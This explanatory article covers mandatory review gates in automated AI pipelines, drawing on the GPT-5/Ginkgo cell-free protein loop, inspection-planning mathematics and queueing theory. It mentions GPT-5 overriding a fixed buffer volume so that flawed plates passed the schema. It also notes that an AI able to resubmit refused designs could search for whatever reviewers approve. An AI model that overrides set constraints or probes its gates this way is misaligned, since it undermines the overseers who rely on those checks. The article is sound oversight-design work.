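# Where to place mandatory pauses in automated AI pipelines that act on the world

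## What an automated pipeline is and what a mandatory pause does

An automated pipeline is a series of automated steps that turns a goal into a physical object or a deployed product. Someone sets the goal, such as a cheaper protein or a lighter bracket. Software produces a design, machines make or install it, and instruments record how it performs. If those results feed into the next round of design, the pipeline is a loop. A laboratory that works this way, with software choosing the experiments and robots carrying them out, is called a self-driving or autonomous laboratory.

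A mandatory pause is a halt that such a pipeline cannot skip. It happens at a gate, where work must stop until a named reviewer, who may be a person or another program, releases it. Pausing right after design wastes no material, but the reviewer has only a file to judge. Pausing after the first test gives the reviewer measurements, but by then the design has been built and may already have caused damage.

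### Four transitions and a way back

A pipeline has four transitions between goal and finished product. Design turns the goal into a file, such as a drawing, a code change or a list of ingredients. Synthesis turns the file into a thing, such as a molecule, a chip mask, a part or, in software, a built program. The first test is the first time that thing runs, reacts or touches a person or a live system. Scale-up takes it from a few units, users or millilitres to many. A return path then carries the results back to the next design.

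Design and synthesis are worth treating as separate steps, even though a design file often goes straight to the machine. Software produces designs cheaply, so a pipeline can discard most of them before it makes any. A reviewer who steps in right after design has to look at all of them, while one who steps in just before synthesis sees only those about to use up material.

Each industry has its own words for these points. Biologists speak of a Design-Build-Test-Learn cycle, and Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) automated all of it in *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*. The cycle has no word for scale-up, which in a laboratory may mean using bigger vessels or selling the procedure to customers. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that rents out robot laboratories, puts procedures through dry runs, wet runs and a formal biological validation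 before selling them, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*.

| Transition | Factory | Software release | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design release | Code review and merge | Protocol or plate design ("Design") |
| Synthesis | Prototype build; for chips, mask making | Build | Dispensing or assembly ("Build") |
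| First test | Bench test, first-article inspection | First run in a test environment, then on a live system | Wet run, assay ("Test") |
| Scale-up | Production ramp | Staged rollout (a small share of users first), then general release | Larger volumes, or sale of the protocol or product |
| Return path | Engineering change | Bug reports and usage data | Data analysis ("Learn") |

The rows match only roughly. A software build takes minutes and costs almost nothing, while a set of chip masks is expensive, so a pause before synthesis means something quite different in the two fields.

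### One loop in detail: GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, published by OpenAI and Ginkgo in February 2026, describes a six-month loop in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells. The experimenter breaks cells open, keeps the fluid that contains their protein-making machinery (the lysate), and adds DNA, salts, building blocks and a source of energy. The target was a green fluorescent protein, which is convenient because a plate reader can measure the yield from the glow.

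GPT-5 designed its experiments for 384-well plates, which are plastic trays of tiny wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, along with standards and controls, and each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. The model wrote the plate design as a structured data file. A schema, a set of formal rules written with the Python library Pydantic, then checked the layout, the controls, the number of copies, whether each reagent was in stock and whether its volume was allowed. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as it needed.

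The team then chose among the remaining files. In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a principal investigator scored them. The next two rounds used no scoring, and in the last round the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. Ginkgo's software converted the chosen files into robot instructions. The robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates for about 20 hours and measured the fluorescence, and custom code sent the data back to GPT-5. The model took about an hour to analyse a batch and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

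People chose the problem, and during the runs their main job was preparing, loading and unloading reagents. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's co-founder, told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that humans set the objective and the "experimental guardrails" up front and left the details of each experiment to the model. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every robot protocol, and the team deliberately kept GPT-5 out of that work.

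Staff intervened repeatedly between rounds. GPT-5's early notebook entries recorded that supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the dispensers could handle them accurately, and the median variation per plate fell to 17%. GPT-5 also kept proposing reagents that were not on its list, so many that the team had it rank them. The team then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list for later rounds. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 proposed were not available, so they stayed off the list.

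Before the fourth round, the team made several changes at once. It switched to a new DNA template and a better way of preparing lysate. It gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, data-analysis tools and far more detail about past runs. It also gave the model a preprint of the work that held the cost record, *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, in which Olsen and colleagues had screened 1,231 formulations. The big jump in performance came in that round, but because the changes were made together, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the model.

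After six rounds, the best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the earlier record of $698, and the yield rose by 27%. Both improvements were measured in 2-millilitre tubes, the format used for the earlier record. The same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein in the 384-well plates that the loop used for its search.

The reported size of the experiment varies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 reaction compositions on 580 plates, and the discussion at the end of the preprint gives the same totals. The preprint's round-by-round results section gives 29,527 unique compositions on 480 plates. Smith and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures. The missing 100 plates do not appear to be retests in 96-well plates, because Blotnick, in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5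 Achieves 40% Improvement*, describes all 580 as 384-well plates.

The 36,000 may include recipes that appeared on more than one plate, while the 29,527 leaves the repeats out. At 78 mixtures a plate, 480 plates hold 37,440 mixtures, and four copies of each make 149,760 wells, close to the "almost 150,000 datapoints" in the discussion. Repeats would still not explain the 580 plates. The smaller total is also inconsistent with the compositions listed for the six rounds, which add up to 28,008, because repeats between rounds could only push that sum above 29,527. The plates do add up to 480, and the team counts its errors against that number.

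Two plates had flawed designs. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a base buffer to make room for more reagents, which brought the wells to over 20 microlitres. On the other, an error in its code for converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with glucose and ribose but none of the other variable ingredients, so no protein formed. Both plates passed the schema check and were run. According to the preprint, the team discovered the flaws after execution. Scientific American gives a different account of what seems to be the first case. It reports that GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number, and that technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

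### Whether a design can run and whether it should

The glucose-and-ribose plate passed the schema's checks and the robots made it, but it was not worth making. A check that a design *can* run covers whether the file is well formed and whether the equipment can carry it out. Deciding whether it *should* run means judging whether the result is worth the cost and the possible harm. The Ginkgo schema was built for the first task, and people did the second themselves. They chose a harmless protein for the whole campaign before it began, and they decided which reagents the model could use, including those they added between rounds.

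With more dangerous chemistry, the difference can have much worse consequences than a wasted plate. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A language model can write a protocol that passes every syntax check and still causes a runaway reaction or a toxic release.

Engineers have been moving parts of the second question into software. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that lets a robot act only if three conditions are met: the command is well formed, it fits the current stage of the experiment, and it is physically feasible. For example, the robot may not pick up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. These conditions still mostly test whether the robot can perform the action. The VERID system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) goes further, with a simulation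 before execution that also rejects combinations of reagents that could react dangerously. Some hazards, however, depend on the state of the room at that moment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a plate sealer whose metal parts stay hot after use. Even if the code is correct, the hand-off to the next machine or to a person can cause a burn unless something enforces the cooling time.

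None of these checks covers the purpose of the work. A stretch of DNA that makes a pathogen spread more easily may be simple to synthesise and harmless to the machine that makes it. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute (JGI) therefore has people review proposals for DNA synthesis and judge whether the DNA should be made, which a schema for plate layouts cannot do. Applicants must state whether the work would, among other things, make a vaccine ineffective, raise a pathogen's virulence or help it evade detection. An applicant who writes only "None" under broader implications can expect a request for changes and a delay of three weeks or longer.

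### The parts of a gate

Four things define a gate: what triggers it, what the reviewer sees, who may release the work, and what happens if nobody answers. A laboratory that leaves any of these unspecified may have a weaker safeguard than it thinks.

A pause can apply to every item, as with the Ginkgo schema, or only to risky ones. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets AI agents operate laboratory hardware, uses both approaches. Software checks every command for a known name, the required inputs and permitted values, and a separate approval step is available for higher-risk hardware actions. Pausing only on risky items saves reviewers' time, but somebody has to decide what counts as risky, and it should not be the model whose work is under review.

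Reviewers can catch only the problems they can detect from the information they are given. The Ginkgo schema covered the plate file but not the reasoning behind it. JGI's reviewers depend heavily on what applicants choose to write down. VERID gives its human reviewers a more detailed reconstruction that matches each line of code with video of the robot and the history of every well. However, they get it after the run, too late to stop that experiment, although it can help improve the next one.

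A specific person should have the power to release the pause. It also matters whether the system can resubmit a refused design. When LabEvolver's gate refuses an action, it halts the robot and produces an error log, which the agent uses to plan again. That is sensible for a misplaced test tube. It would work less well when the question is whether something should be done, because a system that can resubmit without limit can end up searching for whatever the reviewer lets through.

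Unlike software, a human reviewer may not reply, perhaps because they are asleep. If the work goes ahead after, say, an hour without a reply, the pause is only a one-hour delay. If the work waits for a reply, the pause is fully mandatory, but machines sit idle and samples may spoil. Waiting can also be unsafe, because a reaction that is already under way continues during the pause. This is a good reason to place pauses where the work can safely wait, such as before the robots dispense anything, rather than halfway through a heating step. Safe-SDL's protocol also puts its checks first. It simulates an operation and tests it against the safety limits before the hardware moves, and any failure sends the operation to an aborted state.

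An alarm, a log and an optional prompt don't force work to stop, though each can resemble a gate on a diagram. An alarm alerts someone to a problem while the work continues. A log records what happened so that someone can look later. Safe-SDL keeps an audit trail alongside its test step, but only the test can stop anything. GPT-5's notebook entries were also a log, which Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, calls an audit trail. The entries led the staff to fix the stock solutions, but no plate had to wait until somebody had read them.

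An optional prompt is the easiest to mistake for a gate, because it asks a person a question. But the work continues even if the person approves it without checking or never opens it. If Scientific American's account is right, the technicians who noticed the negative volume of water were in roughly that position, because they saw the fault in time but nothing required them to stop.

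## How to work out where a pause pays

Factories face the same question when they decide where to put inspectors along a production line, since any machine on the line can spoil the product. Operations research, a field that uses mathematics to plan work, has had formal methods for answering it since the 1960s. These methods also apply to automated pipelines, where a mandatory pause replaces the inspector and the product is a design, a molecule or a program.

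*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) compares two extreme plans. Inspecting after every machine lets the factory find faults before it does more work on the part, but the inspections may cost more than they save. A single inspection at the end is cheap, but a fault from the first machine can then mean repeating every stage. The best plan is often somewhere in between, and each extra place for an inspector doubles the number of possible plans. A line of 21 machines has more than two million, according to *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011). A pipeline with four possible gates (after design, before synthesis, before the first test and before scale-up) has only sixteen, few enough to work out by hand.

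### The value of one gate

A gate is worth having if it prevents more damage than it costs to run. In symbols:

V = d × L − R − W − F

V is the value of the gate. L is the expected downstream loss, the average damage that faulty items would do across all later stages if the gate let them through. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty items that the gate stops. R is the cost of the reviews, W the cost of the delay and F the cost of false stops.

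The loss at each later stage is the number of items that reach it, times the share that are faulty, times the loss per faulty item. L is the sum of these losses. If there are other gates, L includes only the faults that they would miss. The value of a gate therefore depends on the other gates, and two gates that are each worth having alone may not both be worth having.

R is the number of items times the cost of reviewing one. F is the number of sound items times the share wrongly held back, times the cost of holding one back. F can be large when faults are rare. For example, if 1 item in 1,000 is faulty, and a gate stops 80% of the faulty items and 1% of the sound ones, then out of 100,000 items it stops 80 faulty ones and 999 sound ones.

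W depends on how long work queues for a reviewer, which has to be calculated separately. Occasionally a gate reduces waiting by removing faulty items before they occupy other machines. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, give the example of four busy machines that each spoil 5% of what they make. One inspection after the first machine cuts unfinished work on the line by 46%. If only 1 item in 1,000 were faulty, there would be almost no reduction.

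### Checking everything or nothing

*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) showed that, when costs rise in proportion to the number of items, inspecting only some of the items at a point on the production line is never cheaper than the better of inspecting all or none. Trippi (1968), in an MIT master's thesis titled *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, expected production managers to be relieved by this result, since many of them already inspected everything.

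If all the other gates stay as they are and checking one item saves more, on average, than it costs, then checking every other item in the batch is worth just as much, because each has the same chance of being faulty. By the same reasoning, if checking the first item loses money on average, so does checking any of the others.

This rule applies only to items that look alike beforehand. If a quick screen can sort designs into risky and routine ones, the rule applies to each group separately, and the best plan may be to review all the risky designs and none of the routine ones. The rule also fails if reviewers get worse as their workload grows, because whether a check is worthwhile then depends on how many others there are.

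W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, gave a version of the formula above for a single inspection point. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, k1 the cost of inspecting one item, and k2 the cost of fixing a fault that turns up later. Deming's rule is to inspect everything if p is greater than k1/k2, and otherwise to inspect nothing. It assumes that inspection catches every fault and causes no delay or false stops, so each inspection costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average. If the inspector catches only a share d of the faults, p × d must be greater than k1/k2 for inspection to be worthwhile.

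*Process Approach to Determining Quality Inspection Deployment* (Richter and McClellan, 2015), a guide for the US space industry, applies the rule to a circuit board. A factory finds 30 faults in 10,000 opportunities for error, so p is 0.3%. An inspector who costs $50 an hour needs four hours per board, so k1 is $200. If a badly mounted component fails during vibration testing, engineers have to take the board out of its unit, repair it, put everything back and test again. The assumed cost of this, k2, is $100,000. The ratio k1/k2 is 0.2%, which is less than p, so the factory should inspect every board.

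The 0.3% in the example is a rate per opportunity for error, but the $200 is the cost of inspecting a whole board. Each board has many opportunities for error, so the share of boards with at least one fault is probably well above 0.3%, which strengthens the case for inspection.

Deming's rule also depends on conditions that a pipeline may not meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists four: the decision concerns a single part, the final product is tested before it leaves, the product always fails that test if the part is faulty and always passes if the part is good, and replacements are available. The second and third conditions guarantee that every fault is found before the product leaves, so k2 can cover only the cost of repair. When a fault can reach a patient or a live network, k2 also has to include the harm done there.

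Another of Richter and McClellan's examples shows how much depends on k2. In a year of inspecting connections between its test equipment and its flight hardware, a company found 14 defects in 47,019 connections. A bad connection would show up at the next step and cost little to fix, so management dropped the inspection, without trouble. Pleased with the result, it also dropped the inspection of connections between flight parts, without repeating the analysis. A mistake there forced the company to break off a thermal vacuum test, which runs hardware in simulated space conditions. At 14 defects in 47,019 connections, a check pays once a missed defect costs about 3,400 times as much as the check, which would be about $67,000 if an inspection cost $20.

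### Several gates and fallible reviewers

When there are several possible gates, the planner has to choose which ones to use. White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treats this choice as finding the shortest route on a map. Each place on the map is a possible inspection point, and the distance between two places is the cost of going from one inspection to the next, including the work wasted on items that went wrong in between. The shortest route from start to finish gives the set of inspections with the lowest total cost.

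Trippi programmed a variant of White's method and ran it on a line with ten stages, each of which ruined 2% of the items and left another 5% with a repairable fault. When keeping an inspection station open cost $15 per batch, the cheapest plan had one after every stage. At $20, it had one after every second stage, but by Trippi's totals, keeping all ten stations would have cost only 1.4% more. More generally, Trippi found that slightly misplaced stations added little to the total cost. This is reassuring for ordinary production, where faults are frequent and cheap, but less so for a pipeline in which a single missed fault could cost more than everything else combined.

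Trippi assumed perfect inspectors, so no fault got past an inspection. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) allowed for mistakes, so the planner must track how likely an item is to be faulty after it passes each inspection. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the item passes an inspection that catches 70% of faults, the chance falls to about 0.3 in 1,000, which leaves fewer faults for the next inspection to find.

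Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy at each stage is usually to inspect an item if its probability of a fault is on one side of a threshold and let it through otherwise. They also showed that there are exceptions, probably because a check at one stage changes which later checks are worth making. A pipeline operator who sets a risk threshold at each gate separately can therefore end up with an inefficient combination of checks.

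A team deciding where to place its gates should start by measuring its reviewers' average detection rates, which for humans are often lower than people expect. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modelled inspectors with constant, known error rates and inspectors whose performance varied at random. The variability hardly mattered, but under some conditions the level of error had a large effect on how many inspection stations were worth having and where they belonged.

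### Rules of thumb

Few factories solve these equations. Tang and Tang's *When to Inspect!* (1996) lists five rules that need no calculation: inspect after a step likely to produce faults, before a costly step, before a step where a faulty item could jam the machine, before a step that covers up faults, and before an assembly step that would be expensive to undo.

Each rule corresponds to part of the formula. A step that often goes wrong raises L by raising the fault rate. Expensive steps, jams and irreversible assembly raise L by increasing the loss per faulty item. A step that covers up a fault lowers the detection rate of every later gate, sometimes to zero. Trippi's example is an assembly that is simple to test until its outer casing goes on, then impossible to test. Packing code into a finished program can have a similar effect, as can pooling many laboratory samples in one tube.

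The rules have a mixed record. In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, Peters and Williams (1984) tested five of this sort by experiment, checking whether each rule did better under the condition that was supposed to make it work. Several did not. Constraints elsewhere in the production process also affected how well the rules worked.

The formula suggests that this is because each rule uses only one quantity. "Inspect before a costly step" leaves out how many items would need inspecting, how often they are faulty and whether the inspector could spot the fault. The rules are still useful for listing candidate gates, but choosing among those gates requires numbers.

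### A worked example

All the figures in this example are assumed. A pipeline produces 10,000 designs, synthesises 1,000 of them, tests 100 and scales up 2. Without gates, 1 item in 1,000 is faulty at every stage, so selecting for performance does not lower the fault rate. Each gate misses faults independently of the others. The example also assumes, for now, that delay and false stops do no harm.

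| Gate | Items reviewed | Review cost per item | Total review cost | Detection rate | Loss per faulty item at the next step | Expected loss at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After design | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 | 20% | None before synthesis | None before synthesis |
| Before synthesis | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Before first test | 100 | $500 | $50,000 | 70% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
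| Before scale-up | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 80% | $1 billion | $2,000,000 |

With no gates, the expected loss is $2,060,000 per run, and 97% of it comes from scale-up. That is an average over many runs. In almost every run nothing goes wrong at scale-up, but in about 1 run in 500 the loss is $1 billion.

If each gate were the only one, the gate after design would lose money, because it costs $500,000 and prevents $412,000 of loss, or 20% of the expected total. Each of the others would save more than it costs. The gate before synthesis is worth $930,000, the one before the first test $1,385,000, and the one before scale-up $1,560,000.

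These values cannot simply be added together, because the gates catch many of the same faults. Suppose the pipeline has only the last two gates. The first-test gate misses 30% of faults and the scale-up gate misses 20% of those, so 6% get past both. The remaining expected loss is $145,000, made up of $10,000 at synthesis, $15,000 at the first test and $120,000 at scale-up. Reviews add $90,000, bringing the total to $235,000, the lowest of all sixteen plans.

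A third gate, before synthesis, would save $72,500 by halving the remaining loss, but its reviews would cost $100,000. Adding the design gate instead would save only $29,000 and cost $500,000. The design gate would save more than it cost only if each review cost less than $2.90, which would probably require software to do the reviewing.

The first-test gate pays because it removes faulty items that would otherwise have reached the scale-up gate, as well as preventing damage in the first test. It would cost $50,000 and prevent $35,000 of first-test damage, so it would fail Deming's test if the planner counted only that damage.

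The funnel leaves only two items for the last review, so reviewers can afford to spend $20,000 on each. The best plan without a scale-up gate would have gates before synthesis and before the first test, and would cost $462,500. Delay and false stops at scale-up could therefore cost up to $227,500 before that plan became cheaper. If each week of waiting cost a launch $100,000, a review would still be worth it at two weeks but not at three.

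If the loss per faulty item at synthesis rises from $10,000 to $5 million, the expected loss there becomes $5 million and the ranking changes. The loss could be this high if the item is a chemical that poisons the people in the room or a pathogen that infects them, because the harm begins as soon as the item exists.

| Gates in place | Total expected cost, synthesis loss $10,000 | Total expected cost, synthesis loss $5 million |
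|---|---|---|
| None | $2,060,000 | $7,050,000 |
| Scale-up | $500,000 | $5,490,000 |
| First test and scale-up | $235,000 | $5,225,000 |
| Synthesis and scale-up | $370,000 | $2,865,000 |
| Synthesis, first test and scale-up | $262,500 | $2,757,500 |
| All four | $748,000 | $2,744,000 |

The synthesis gate is now the most valuable. Adding it to the two later gates cuts the total by almost $2.5 million, because those gates can't undo harm that has already happened. The design gate saves $513,500 and costs $500,000, so it about breaks even.

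With the two later gates in place, a synthesis gate pays once a faulty item does more than $65,000 of damage at synthesis. The threshold for the design gate is almost $4.9 million, because that gate requires 10,000 reviews, which find only a fifth of the faults. A planner who doesn't know the exact loss can often still tell whether it is above or below $65,000.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula requires a fault rate, which nobody has for a new pipeline. In the first version of the example, the third gate becomes worthwhile if the true rate is 1.4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A team would have to examine tens of thousands of items to tell those two rates apart with any confidence.

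Richter and McClellan describe the same difficulty with tightening bolts. A company had recorded no errors in 1,000 operations and wanted to let technicians check their own work, but unrelated investigations had found three possible errors that the inspectors had missed. Even without those, the clean record would prove little, because a true error rate of 3 in 1,000 would still leave a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 operations. Richter and McClellan would want at least 10,000 operations with no further errors. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found that most of the published models ignore this kind of uncertainty.

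Counting only the faults that a gate catches underestimates the fault rate, because it leaves out the ones that got through. If a design review catches 20% of faults, the true rate is five times the recorded one. A team can correct for this only if it has measured the detection rate separately, for example by planting known faults.

This gives sampling a use that Lindsay and Bishop's result leaves out. Checking a few items may not stop enough faults to justify the expense, but it shows how often the machine goes wrong and whether it is getting worse. Trippi pointed out that real fault rates drift and that inspection data can help a factory correct the machine. GPT-5's notebook entries similarly helped Ginkgo's staff correct the stock solutions.

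Using a single fault rate also treats all faults as equally severe. Richter and McClellan warn that the simple form of Deming's rule ignores severity, even though a loose fibre on a circuit board costs much less to fix than a component that has to be replaced. The calculation should therefore be done separately for each class of fault, with its own rate, loss and detection rate. For the worst class, however, there may be no figure to enter for the loss. If the loss at scale-up were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the synthesis gate would pay for itself in the first version of the example, and at $100 billion even the design gate would. With no upper limit on the loss, every gate that catches anything pays for itself under the formula, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

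When nobody can put a price on a disaster, one option is to set a limit on its probability and look for the cheapest plan that meets it. Lindsay and Bishop's method allows this, because it can take a required quality level in place of a price for each fault. With gates before the first test and before scale-up, the chance that a faulty item goes into scale-up is about 1.2 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the pipeline also needs the synthesis gate, which lowers the chance to 0.6 in 10,000 and raises the expected cost by $27,500. That is a small increase if the alternative is a loss too large to price, although somebody still has to choose the limit and defend it.

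Another assumption in the inspection models is that faults are accidents. A machine that drills holes in the wrong place does not adapt to the inspector, but a person who wants to make something dangerous does, and an AI system that gets another attempt after each refusal may too. Suppose a gate stops 80% of bad designs and each revised version has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one has passed is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Limiting resubmissions and showing the next reviewer a record of refusals reduce this risk more than a small improvement in the detection rate.

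The advice to check everything or nothing is also less reliable when there is an adversary. If attackers learn that nobody reviews a certain class of designs, they will put their work in that class, so the decision not to inspect will raise its fault rate. Random checks can then be worthwhile even where the original fault rate would not have justified any.

The last problem is that gates may miss the same faults. *Inspection Allocation in Manufacturing Systems Using Stochastic Search Techniques* (Viswanadham, Sharma and Taneja, 1996) models repeated inspections by multiplying their miss rates, so three checks that each miss 20% of faults let only 0.8% through. This works if the misses are independent, as when each comes from a moment's inattention, but if the inspection method cannot detect a fault, every repeat will miss it too. For example, running the Ginkgo schema a second time would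 have passed the same two flawed plates.

This kind of overlap can change which gates are worth having. In the first version of the example, 6% of faults get past both the first-test gate and the scale-up gate if their misses are independent. If the scale-up gate misses only faults that the first-test gate has also missed, 20% get past both, and the total cost of that plan rises from $235,000 to $515,000. The scale-up gate alone would cost less, at $500,000. If the synthesis gate works by a different method and its misses are still independent, the best pair becomes synthesis and scale-up, at $370,000, even though the synthesis gate was not worth adding before.

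Even partial overlap can make the synthesis gate worth adding as a third, once about 9% of faults get past both later gates instead of 6%. Two reviewers are likely to miss the same faults if they read the same file, use the same checklist or rely on the same AI model, and the second may look less carefully after seeing the first one's approval. A team can measure the overlap by sending the same planted faults through both gates, without telling the second reviewer what the first decided, and counting how many pass both.

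## What a pause costs in time

The cost of waiting (W in the formula for a gate's value) is the time work spends at the gate multiplied by the delay cost, which is the loss per hour or day. Time at the gate includes the wait for a reviewer, so a 15-minute review can hold up work for a week if the reviewer is busy.

### What waiting uses up

The cost of idle equipment varies by laboratory. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told an investor that people, space and equipment make up 95% of the cost of conventional laboratory work, while reagents make up 90% of the cost in Ginkgo's automated model, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Rent and salaries continue during a pause, but the laboratory uses reagents only when it runs experiments. If Kelly's figures are right, a pause wastes less money in the automated laboratory than in a conventional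 one, especially if another customer can use the machines in the meantime.

Some materials change or degrade during a pause. In the GPT-5 loop, incubations meant to last 20 hours could run for a different time when the laboratory was busy, and from the fourth round Smith and colleagues gave the model the actual times. A mandatory pause between dispensing and measurement would add to this problem, because measuring a reaction after 30 hours instead of 20 makes it a different experiment.

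Waiting also postpones the benefit. If a new recipe would save a company $10,000 a week, a three-week pause costs it $30,000.

A pause can also slow learning when a pipeline uses each result to choose its next action. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent use each result from a chemical analyser to pick the next sample. When they replayed the recorded data, the agent reached the best of the tested reaction conditions at about its seventh measurement, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. A gate that forced the team to fix the whole list of samples in advance would lose some of that advantage, but probably not all of it, since a chemist's list should beat a random one.

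### Why queues grow so fast

Work arrives irregularly, so items can queue even when the reviewer has enough time for all of them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. S is the average time a review takes, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by S. The formula assumes that items arrive at random and join a single queue for one reviewer.

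If review lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, c is 1 and the middle term disappears. At 90% utilisation, an item then waits, on average, nine times the average review time before its own review starts. If reviews average one hour, an item takes an average of ten hours, including its review.

| Utilisation | Total time in review-times, exponential lengths | Total time if all reviews take equally long |
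|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 50.5 |

Going from 90% to 95% takes only about 6% more work but roughly doubles the total time. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

Sharing a queue among several reviewers shortens waits a lot. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the multi-reviewer version of the formula. If review lengths are exponentially distributed and each reviewer is busy 90% of the time, an item takes about 5.3 review-times to get through with two reviewers and 1.7 with ten. A large company can therefore keep its reviewers busier than a small laboratory can without causing long waits.

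A small laboratory has to pay for reviewers' idle time, which is expensive if the reviewers are scarce specialists. Battelle's *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?* makes this point about the experts who examine suspicious DNA orders. If orders come irregularly, keeping these experts on screening may be less profitable than assigning them to work that earns revenue.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limit on each reviewer's load. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or add reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers may clear the queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that, if the aim is to save time overall, reviewers should let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked as the queue grows. Waiting times can then look acceptable while the detection rate falls.

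### When the other steps speed up

Suppose a round takes ten days of design, synthesis and testing, plus one day at a gate. The gate takes up 9% of the round. If automation cuts the other steps to one day, the gate takes up half, and if it cuts them to 2.4 hours, the gate takes up 91%. The round still takes at least a day, so automating the other steps can't make it more than eleven times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

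Once most developers at Anthropic were running several coding agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review the code, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company now has AI agents do much of the reviewing and reserves human review for regulated or critical code.

Faster steps also send more work to the gate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a code change at Meta rose by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, which together mean roughly three times as much code per developer. If the reviewing work grew in proportion, a reviewer who had been busy 30% of the time would now be busy 93% of the time, and the total time per change would rise from 1.4 times the length of a review to about 14 times. Meta does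 not publish how busy its reviewers are, but the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting.

Figures from CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, also suggest that work is piling up before the final step. In 2026, the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but fell 7% on the main branch, which holds the accepted code. Larridin, a software vendor which reports the figures, cautions that they do not prove review is the bottleneck everywhere.

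### Stopping the line or holding one item

A line-stopping gate halts all work until the reviewer answers, while an item-holding gate sets one item aside and lets the rest continue. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) models a factory with item-holding inspections and unlimited storage in front of every machine and inspection station. A part waiting for inspection does not block the machines before it, but the slowest station, which may be an inspection station, still limits how much the factory can produce.

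An extra inspection can even raise output in Raviv's model, because faulty parts go back only as far as the previous inspection. If ten equally fast machines each spoil 5% of parts and the only inspection is at the end, each machine has to process 1.67 parts for every good one that leaves. Adding an inspection halfway cuts that to 1.29, so the line can produce 29% more, provided the inspectors keep up.

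Suppose a gate in a laboratory flags 6 of 128 plates, and a reviewer needs two hours for each, one after another. Stopping the line would delay the whole laboratory by 12 hours. Holding only the flagged plates would delay just those six, unless the software needs all 128 results before it can design the next round. A gate therefore causes much less delay when the loop can continue with the other 122.

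Stopping everything makes sense when the items are likely to share a fault. If a stock solution is bad, each new plate will be bad too, so holding only one achieves little. A pause can also stop just part of the work. After an incident, Meta can pause a single source of automated changes while the others continue. It also developed its risk score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, partly so that low-risk changes could go ahead during code freezes, when the company otherwise stops accepting changes.

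Reviewing items in batches saves the reviewer from starting afresh each time, but early items have to wait for the rest. The wait can be long if a committee meets monthly. Under Colorado State University's *Submission Deadlines & Meeting Dates*, a biosafety form that arrives on 29 January goes to the committee 13 days later, while one that arrives a day later waits 40 days.

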